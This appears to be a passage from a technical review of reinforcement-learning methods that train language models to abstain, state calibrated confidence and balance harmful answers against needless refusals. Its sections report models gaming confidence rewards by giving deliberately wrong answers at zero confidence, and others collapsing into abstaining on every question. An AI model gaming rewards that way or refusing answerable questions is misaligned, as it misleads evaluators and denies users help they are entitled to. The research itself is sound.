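Importance weighting, the classical statistical correction for a change of distribution, multiplies each example by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one. Suppose the older model was right half the time and the current model is right 80% of the time. The average importance weight is then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for right answers and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for wrong ones. In theory, uncorrected old data therefore give failures too much weight if the model has since improved.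 The theory gives no reason to favour successes beyond this correction, because exact weights would make the baseline neutral again.

The theory also predicts that wrong answers need different weights. Mistakes the current model still makes should keep their weight, while those it no longer makes should lose nearly all of it. A single weight per class would be enough only if the mix of mistakes stayed the same, as the classical correction for class frequencies assumes. Training changes that mix, so DRPO's fading penalties are closer to the theory than one global weight is. According to Huo and colleagues, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, which caps the importance weights on wrong answers at 1, is a special case of their fading rule.

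Exact weights are impractical for long answers. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) derives the correct weight for a token as the product of the probability ratios of all tokens up to and including it. After 1,000 tokens, this weight is about 0.00004 if every token has become 1% less likely, and about 21,000 if every token has become 1% more likely. Most methods therefore use only the token's own ratio. The paper's method, MinPRO, multiplies that ratio by the smallest earlier ratio in the answer.

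They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on answers that were 64 to 79 updates old and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.0 |
| Asymmetric REINFORCE | 47.2 |
| Full product of ratios, capped | 52.7 |
| Token's own ratio, capped | 56.6 |
| MinPRO | 58.3 |
| GRPO on nearly fresh answers | 57.8 |

Asymmetric REINFORCE recovered almost none of the accuracy that GRPO lost on old answers. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to it, because Lei and colleagues scored each method at its best checkpoint, which hides the late collapses that the offset is meant to prevent. Weighting by the full product of ratios did worse than weighting by the token's own ratio, even though the product is theoretically correct, evidently because its extreme values did more harm than the correction did good.

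Capping the weights also makes the baseline matter again. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* shows that with capped weights, a negative baseline discourages making any answer much more likely than it was under the old model, while a positive one makes the model more deterministic. Developers who cap the weights therefore still have to choose how strongly to favour right answers.

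## Penalising wrong answers more than abstentions

When every answer is either right or wrong, the best policy is to be right as often as possible, regardless of how right and wrong answers are weighted. If a model can also abstain by answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, the penalty for a wrong answer determines which questions it should attempt.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model would be right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

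p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means

p > L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 0.5 for L = 1 and 10/11 (about 0.91) for L = 10. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.6 points by answering at L = 1 and loses an average of 1.2 at L = 10.

This is the classical cost rule with C_FP equal to L and C_FN equal to 1, because a wrong answer scores L points less than abstaining, and abstaining scores 1 point less than a correct answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, call the result Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper on classifiers that can abstain.

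Some developers fix the penalty at 1 and vary the reward for abstaining, a, which makes the threshold (1 + a)/2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. Raising a from 0 to 0.3 has the same effect on the best policy as raising L from 1 to 1.86.

With abstention as a third outcome, probability taken from wrong answers can go to abstentions instead of right answers, so L affects the direction of the expected update as well as its size.

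GRPO applies the threshold within each group of sampled answers. If a group of n samples has R right answers and W wrong ones, its mean reward is (R − LW)/n, and each abstention has an advantage of (LW − R)/n. This advantage is positive exactly when the share of attempted answers that are right is below L/(1 + L). With five right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions, it is −0.5 at L = 1 and +0.63 at L = 10.

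### Why models guess

Ordinary RLVR treats an abstention as a wrong answer, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that when a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a better expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

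Kalai and colleagues argue that confident falsehoods persist through training because developers optimise models for such tests. Their proof covers only the scoring, and they do not test the claim about developers. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the same rule solved for L. A threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. They list a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3. Evaluators could then check whether a model's accuracy and error rates change appropriately with the threshold, without asking it for a numerical confidence.

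Stating the penalty may not be enough to make a model abstain, though. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt offered "I don't know" as an option, set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer, and instructed the model to maximise its expected score. On school mathematics, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever abstained, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 25, a model that always answers and is wrong 6% of the time averages −0.56 points per question, so it would score higher by abstaining on every question.

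In one case, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number. The models responded more to the penalty on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that were much harder for them. GPT-4o's abstention rate on GPQA rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100. None of these models is current, and newer ones may respond differently.

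### Training on logic puzzles

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their main experiment used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which are which. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B at each penalty (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20) on 80,000 puzzles, about a third of them hard, and tested each copy on 10,000 more. The penalty for a malformed or unfinished answer was one and a half times that for a wrong one.

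Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Penalties of 1 to 5 reduced errors to below 2% in the reported training curves. The penalised models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart. In the final test at a penalty of 1, the model solved 77.5% of puzzles and abstained on 19.5%. The remaining 3% were wrong or malformed answers.

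With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Mohamadi and colleagues take the fall as evidence that the model was learning where to abstain and had not lost the ability to solve puzzles. The initial rise may also have been reasonable, because early in training about a quarter of answers to easy puzzles ran past the length limit, and each would have lost the model 15 points.

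The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. This was a training failure rather than the best response to the penalty. Always abstaining scores 0, but the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 points per puzzle when scored with a penalty of 20.

### Mathematics and the test of the threshold

The second experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH. The table gives percentages from 16 samples on each of 2,538 validation problems. The researchers also used these problems to choose when to stop training. The last column, calculated from the others, estimates the accuracy of the answers each model gave up relative to the model in the row above.

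| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Accuracy of answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.48 | 11.44 | 0.08 | 88.6 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 87.61 | 6.25 | 6.13 | 93.3 | 14 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 85.78 | 6.05 | 8.16 | 93.4 | 90 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 81.81 | 5.23 | 12.96 | 94.0 | 83 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 62.85 | 2.75 | 34.39 | 95.8 | 88 |

Accuracy on answered questions is above the threshold in every row, but this is weak evidence of calibration. The threshold applies to each question separately, and a model with high average accuracy can still answer many questions where its chance of being correct is below the threshold. Even the unpenalised model, which answers nearly everything, is accurate enough on average to pass the thresholds for penalties of 1, 2 and 5.

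The last column is a stricter test. If the models followed the rule exactly, the questions that the model with a penalty of 5 attempts and the model with a penalty of 10 abstains on would have a chance of success between 83.3% and 90.9%. The estimate of 88% fits this range. The estimates for penalties of 1 and 5 also fit, but the model with a penalty of 2 abstained on questions where the answers would have been 90% accurate, while the rule predicts 50–67%. That row covers only 2% of answers, and separately trained models differ in other ways, so the agreement is encouraging but approximate.

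Individual questions fit the rule less well. Mohamadi and colleagues list two puzzles that the unpenalised model solved on every attempt, but the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on them about 70% of the time. They chose these puzzles as extreme cases, and the penalised model may have become worse at solving them. Still, a well-calibrated model that could solve them as reliably as the unpenalised model would have answered.

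The researchers also scored each model at penalties other than the one it was trained with. On the puzzles, the model trained without a penalty scored highest when wrong answers carried no penalty, with 0.837 points, but fell to −2.36 at a penalty of 20. On MATH, the model trained with the evaluation penalty scored highest at penalties of 0, 1 and 10. At 2 and 5, a model trained with a lower penalty scored highest, by about 0.01 or less. No single model was best at every penalty, and small changes in the training penalty made little difference.

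Several models can also work in sequence. The most cautious answers first, and when a model abstains, the question goes to a less cautious one. On MATH, a sequence of the four penalised models got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the model with a penalty of 1 alone. The approach helped more on the puzzles, where adding the unpenalised model at the end raised accuracy to 88.1% with an average of 2.2 queries.

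### Transfer to unseen medical questions

Abstention could depend on familiar features of the training questions, such as the length of a puzzle. To check this, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of short medical exam questions, and tested it on MedQA, whose clinical case descriptions are about ten times as long. The table gives percentages for MedQA.

| Penalty | Threshold | Attempted | Accuracy when answering | Accuracy of answers given up |
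|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 52.5 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 75.6 | 56.6 | 40 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 26.0 | 72.8 | 48 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 5.6 | 85.7 | 69 |

The pattern holds well in the new format. The accuracy of the answers the model gives up is within the predicted range at penalties of 1 and 5 and just below it at 2. But the model isn't accurate enough on medical questions for a high penalty to be useful. At a penalty of 5, it earns about 0.8 points per 100 questions, hardly more than it would by never answering. At a penalty of 10, it abstains on 99.5% of questions.

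These prompts also stated the penalty, but that wording does not seem to have contributed to the change. Before penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 moved the model's abstention rate on MedMCQA only from 6.6% to 5.9%.

### TruthRL and factual questions

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, with relevant documents supplied. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, with another model judging correctness. The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining.

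| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved the errors and reduced right answers by only 3.7 points. The first row supports the argument about guessing, because the untrained model abstained on about 8% of questions and almost never did after training with no advantage for abstaining. When the reward rose from 0 to +0.5, about 63% of the answers the model gave up were right, which matches the threshold rule's prediction of 50–75%.

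Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining works best, but their main score gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the same values as the neutral reward scheme. If the evaluation gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with +0.5 for abstaining would score 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2.

The effect carried over to school mathematics, where errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right answers rose slightly. But training depended heavily on the judge. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule-based checker, the model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right, probably because the checker rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. At a penalty of 1, a checker that rejects half of all correct answers makes abstaining at least as good as answering, even when the model is certain.

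### Collapse into universal abstention

The threshold rule assumes that a model can decide about each question separately. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could respond mainly to its average accuracy instead. It got 70.1% of its attempts at school mathematics problems right, so always answering breaks even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. At four times that penalty, the trained model abstained on at least 99% of test problems, including all those it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At a quarter of the break-even penalty, it answered nearly everything, including most problems on which its chance of success was below the threshold.

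At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model still answered 94% of problems. Its accuracy on the training problems it attempted rose above the new 75% threshold within 40 steps, before it had learned to abstain. Whether a penalty causes collapse therefore depends partly on how fast the model improves.

Che and colleagues traced how abstention spreads from hard questions to easy ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of both, chosen so that always answering would lose points. On easy questions, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% of these questions right. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. The penalties on hard questions evidently changed parameters that control abstention on all questions.

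A model that almost always abstains recovers slowly because the gradient on the choice between answering and abstaining is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of attempting an answer. When P is close to zero, the model rarely samples an attempt that could show that answering is worthwhile. A penalty for drifting from the reference model helps little because its gradient shrinks by the same factor. One run with a 7-billion-parameter model did recover, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

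GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a further problem when attempts are rare. In a group of seven abstentions and one attempt, the attempt has an advantage of √7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty L is. The effective penalty is therefore 1, so training encourages answers with a chance of success above 50%, even if the developer set L to 10 to get a threshold of 91%. TruthRL already uses a penalty of 1, so its threshold is unaffected. Neither Mohamadi and colleagues nor Bottman and Oblomkov divided by the standard deviation, so this problem did not cause their collapses.

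## Training for stated confidence and for changing error costs

Training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers fits a model to one assumption about how serious errors are, and a developer who needs a different assumption has to train again. Classical practice is more flexible because a doctor with a calibrated estimate of a patient's risk can apply any threshold to it afterwards. Researchers have tried to give language models this flexibility in two ways. Either the model states its confidence and the user applies a threshold, or the user writes the required accuracy into the prompt and the model decides whether to answer.

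### Rewards for honest confidence

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. The rule is proper if honesty gives the best expected score. One example is the Brier score, here the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

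The expected score is lowest, and so best, at q = p. A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.21 on average if its stated confidence is 70%, 0.25 if it is 50% and 0.30 if it is 100%. Using the plain difference instead of its square would make the rule improper. The expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4q, so the model would do best by always stating 100% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added this rule to RLVR and called the method RLCR. The model writes an answer and a confidence, and its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right.

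They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Two thirds of the questions lacked at least one of the relevant paragraphs. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bins by confidence.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets (%) | Calibration error on six other datasets |
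|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's error of 0.37 is the same as that of a model that claims 100% confidence in every answer and is right 63% of the time. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced the error only to 0.34, so the improvement came mainly from the reward.

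Low calibration error is not enough for choosing which questions to answer. A model that is right 60% of the time and always outputs a confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. After training on mathematics, RLCR and the separate classifier both had a calibration error of 0.10, but the classifier distinguished right from wrong answers better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR.

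### Confidence as an average over error costs

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the same reward from the threshold rule in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a user wants answers only when the chance of being right is at least t. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, the threshold for answering is t.

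Now let the model state a confidence q, and let a simple rule keep the answer if q is at least t and replace it with an abstention otherwise. Averaging the score over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives

right answer: 2q − q²

wrong answer: −q²

The first line equals 1 − (1 − q)², which is RLCR's reward, so rewarding honest confidence amounts to training for every threshold at once. Weighting the thresholds equally puts half of the weight on penalties below 1 and only a tenth on penalties above 9. Wu and colleagues also tried an average that gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which leads to a reward based on the logarithm of the confidence.

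They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Compared with ordinary PPO training, the Brier-type reward reduced a smoothed calibration error from 0.560 to 0.177 and raised the ROC-AUC from 0.79 to 0.90. Accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% for PPO. But PPO already trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and using the critic's final prediction as the confidence gave a lower calibration error of 0.061.

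The critic's advantage disappeared on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Its error there was 0.665, compared with 0.459 for the model that stated its confidence and 0.821 for the untrained model. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The model that stated its confidence did improve, but with 5.8% of its answers correct and an error of 0.459, its stated confidence must still have averaged roughly 50%.

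### Wrong answers on purpose

Confidence rewards can also encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the Brier score is the whole reward, a model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. RLCR's reward for correctness removes this incentive, but only if it is large enough relative to the confidence term. With a doubled Brier penalty, an honest attempt with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so it scores better on those questions. With a logarithmic penalty, the break-even point is about 0.65.

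Damani and colleagues showed this on a toy task in which the model sees at most five draws and predicts which of five options will be drawn next. With the logarithmic penalty, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. It had perfect calibration but zero accuracy, while the model with the Brier penalty got 34.4% right.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour on ordinary datasets. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed and on the easy part of DeepMath, a mathematics dataset.

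| Reward | HotpotQA, easy (%) | HotpotQA, medium (%) | HotpotQA, hard (%) | DeepMath, easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and logarithm | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the doubled Brier penalty, the model gave up a larger share of its right answers on harder HotpotQA questions, as the theory predicts. But on a third dataset, BigMath, the same reward hardly changed accuracy, even on hard problems the model solved only about 32% of the time. The theory predicts when failing deliberately earns more reward, but not whether a model will learn to do so during training.

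Tan and colleagues also prove that when scores are averaged over thresholds, with any non-negative weights, a model can't gain by failing deliberately. At each threshold, a better chance of being right can't lower the best achievable score, so it can't lower the average either.

The choice of weights still affects whether overconfidence or underconfidence is penalized more. If the penalty is the unscaled t/(1 − t) and all thresholds count equally, a model that states confidence q receives an average reward of q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. For a model that is right half the time, stating 70% instead of 50% then lowers expected reward by 0.055, while stating 30% lowers it by 0.032. Under the Brier rule, both errors lower it by 0.04.

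Tan and colleagues use such differences to order eight rewards from overconfident to underconfident. Correctness alone is at the overconfident end, the Brier reward is near the middle, and the reward with log(1 − q) is at the underconfident end. Three small models mostly followed this order after training, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many answers were malformed. The most cautious reward also lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%, even though it gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

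### Putting the required accuracy in the prompt

When a model states its confidence, something outside the model has to apply the threshold. Wu and colleagues also tried to train the decision directly, using a method they call Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and applied the penalty of t/(1 − t) that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

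The method failed. On AIME 2024, the abstention rate barely changed with the stated threshold, and the model abstained too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with a single model trained on MATH with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 across their separately trained models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better. This makes sense because, until a model learns to use the number in the prompt, random penalties have the same expected effect as their average.

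### How normalisation erases the penalty

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace the failure of Explicit Risk Thresholding to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of answers to one question contains only two reward values, a higher one H and a lower one B, and a share s of the answers gets H. The mean is sH + (1 − s)B, so the distances from it are

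higher reward: (1 − s)(H − B)

lower reward: −s(H − B)

The standard deviation is (H − B)√(s(1 − s)). Dividing by it cancels H − B and leaves

higher reward: √((1 − s)/s)

lower reward: −√(s/(1 − s))

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards removes the effect of the penalty from the advantages of both right and wrong answers. With six right answers and two wrong ones, a right answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and a wrong one −1.73, whether the confidence target is 50% with a 1-point penalty for errors or 90% with a 9-point penalty. Without the division, the advantages are 0.5 and −1.5 at the lower target and 2.5 and −7.5 at the higher one.

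Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve information about the size of the penalty. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training, while groups with a single outcome, which produce no update, became the most common kind. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't solve the problem.

This explanation does not account for the weak response in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment, because they did not divide by the standard deviation. Their run may have been too short. It lasted 150 steps, whereas He and colleagues' settings imply almost 600.

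### RLEC and its scaling schedule

He and colleagues' method, RLEC, subtracts the group mean but omits the division. That restores the penalty but creates another problem, since t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1 and a few questions with high targets can dominate the update. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b. The expected reward for answering becomes

(1 − t)^(b − 1) · (p − t)

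This is positive exactly when p is above t, so the scaling preserves the threshold for every b. At a 90% target with b = 0, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9 points. With b = 1, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 so that high targets influence training strongly at first and less later.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and HotpotQA questions, with targets between 0% and 90%, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstention increased from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. On AIME problems, the model adjusted its behavior even when targets were one percentage point apart, including at some targets above the training range. At low targets, it withheld many wrong answers and very few right ones.

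An average accuracy of 81% is still nine points short of a 90% target, and some benchmarks fell further short. He and colleagues measured the average shortfall over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. It was zero on school mathematics and MATH, but 0.16 on graduate-level science questions, 0.26 on AA-Omniscience, a broad test of factual knowledge, and 0.38 on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figure implies that only about 8% of the answers the model chose to give were right. A target in the prompt can't make a model reliable on questions where it assigns high confidence to wrong answers.

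The evidence for the schedule is weaker than the evidence for removing the division. In the next table, a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t and an abstention scores 0. The scores are averaged over questions and targets.

| Scaling | Accuracy without abstention (%) | Average shortfall | Score | Response to the target during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, b = 0 | 57.0 | 0.010 | 0.222 | Early, but with sharp swings |
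| Fixed, b = 0.5 | 57.2 | 0.008 | 0.222 | Only after about 400 steps |
| Fixed, b = 1 | 58.3 | 0.029 | 0.198 | Almost none |
| Scheduled, 0 to 1 | 57.4 | 0.013 | 0.214 | From mid-training, then steady |

Fixing b at 0.5 gave a smaller shortfall and a higher score than the schedule did. He and colleagues prefer the schedule because it preserved accuracy slightly better and made the model respond sooner. They trained each version only once, so the differences in the final results could be due to chance.

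### Abstention rewards that depend on the question

The reward for abstaining can also vary between questions without any instruction from the user. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases it on the other answers in the same group. The method initially treats every success rate as equally likely, updates on the right and wrong answers, and calculates the probability u that the true rate is below 50%. The reward for abstaining is 0.5(2u − 1), which is 0.39 after one right answer and four wrong ones (u = 0.89) and −0.39 after four right and one wrong.

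An attempted answer earns 1 if correct or −1 if wrong, minus half the Brier score of the model's confidence. This confidence is the average probability of the answer's tokens, not a number the model states.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with TruthRL, which always gives a reward of 0 for abstaining, on three question-answering datasets with retrieved documents. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrong answers fell from 22.9% to 19.2% of all responses and right answers rose from 38.3% to 40.0%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrong answers fell by 6.1 points, but right answers also fell, by 6.2. The Llama model had mostly become more cautious, which is no improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one.

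The adaptive reward contributed little to these results. Replacing it with a constant 0 lowered accuracy on answered questions by 1.6 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. One reason may be that Zhang and colleagues kept the division by the standard deviation, which removes much of the difference between a large and a small abstention reward when a group has only wrong answers and abstentions. Their method also has a fixed threshold, so a user can't change how heavily an error counts.

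### Whether to separate confidence from costs

In theory, if a model's confidence is accurate, applying a threshold of L/(1 + L) to it gives the same decisions as training with a penalty of L. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on MATH by comparing one RLCR model, with the appropriate threshold for each penalty, against models trained separately for each penalty. The last column shows the difference in points per 100 problems.

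| Penalty | RLCR: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Separate model: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Advantage of separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 / 11.3 / 0.0 | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 | 18.6 |

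The large gap at a penalty of 10 is partly a calibration problem that a developer could fix. Raising the threshold from 83% to 91% made RLCR withhold answers that were right about 92% of the time, slightly above the 90.9% needed to justify answering. Keeping them would have closed about 6 points of the gap. The remaining 12 points suggest that RLCR's confidence did not separate the safest answers from the rest well enough, perhaps because its reward puts so little weight on high penalties. The comparison somewhat favours the separate models, since Mohamadi and colleagues chose each one's stopping point on the same problems, using the penalty it was trained for.

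RLEC is a closer comparison because it also uses one model for all targets. RLCR scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), but RLEC scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236), mainly because RLCR gave too many wrong answers on the two tests of factual knowledge. When He and colleagues plotted the error rate against the share of questions answered, the two methods performed about equally well.

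RLEC's lower average shortfall at the smaller size, 0.013 against RLCR's 0.090, is misleading because He and colleagues counted accuracy as zero when a model answered nothing. RLCR would average exactly 0.090 over ten targets if it met every target up to 80% and abstained on everything at 90%.

Training for stated confidence separately from error costs has therefore not outperformed building those costs into training. The two perform about equally when the penalty for errors is low, and training for the specific penalty does better when it is high. This differs from Autor and colleagues' results with image classifiers, where ordinary training followed by an adjustment worked better. Unlike those classifiers, a language model has to learn to state its confidence, and the reward used to train it to do so is itself an average over error costs. The case for stated confidence is mainly practical,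 since one model can serve users with different error costs. A developer who knows that the penalty for errors will be high has good reason to train for that penalty.

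## Harmful answers and needless refusals

Deciding whether to refuse a request is like deciding whether to abstain from answering a hard question. A model can err by complying with a harmful request or by needlessly refusing a harmless one. Safety training has to balance these two errors, but much of the evidence about that balance covers only one of them.

### The cost of each error

Suppose complying with a harmful request is K times as bad as refusing a harmless one. By the classical rule for minimizing expected loss, the model should refuse when the chance of harm is above 1/(1 + K). For example, a question about dangerous mixtures of household chemicals might have a 5% chance of coming from someone with bad intentions. If K is 10, the threshold is 9.1%. The expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 from answering and 0.95 from refusing, so the model should answer. If K is 50, the threshold falls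 to 2.0% and the expected loss from answering rises to 2.5, so the model should refuse. The two expected losses are equal when K is 19.

Changing K, the weight of a harmful answer relative to a needless refusal, reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the model has to recognize harm better. If 1,000 requests look equally risky to a model and 50 of them are harmful, it can answer them all and give 50 harmful answers, or refuse them all and make 950 needless refusals. K only determines which of these is better. If the model learns to pick out a group of 100 that contains 45 of the harmful requests, it can refuse only that group, which leaves 5 harmful answers and 55 needless refusals. The weighted total of errors then falls from 500 to 105 at K = 10, and from 950 to 305 at K = 50.

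### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness automatically. Its annotators ranked answers separately on each quality. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, compared with 61.7% for annotators who gave one overall preference. The method trains a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model is also trained on a label marking each answer as harmful or harmless, so that harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below.

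The language model then learns to maximise reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. In practice, it trains on the combined score

reward − λ · cost

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of harm. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard update, which moves λ in the direction of the violation and never lets it fall below zero:

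new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (average cost − limit))

With a step size of 0.1, an average harm score 0.5 above the limit raises λ, the weight on harm, from 1 to 1.05, while a score 0.5 below the limit lowers it to 0.95. The developer therefore chooses a tolerable amount of harm, and training adjusts λ to achieve it. Because the limit applies to an average over the training prompts, adding more dangerous prompts raises λ even if the developer's view of harm hasn't changed.

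After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The drop wasn't due to the multiplier alone, because each round also added new human labels, and the later rounds included prompts that had exposed weaknesses.

Dai and colleagues tested the adaptive multiplier more directly against seven fixed values: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used GPT-4 to compare each resulting model with the original Alpaca for helpfulness and harmlessness. Values of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adaptive multiplier.

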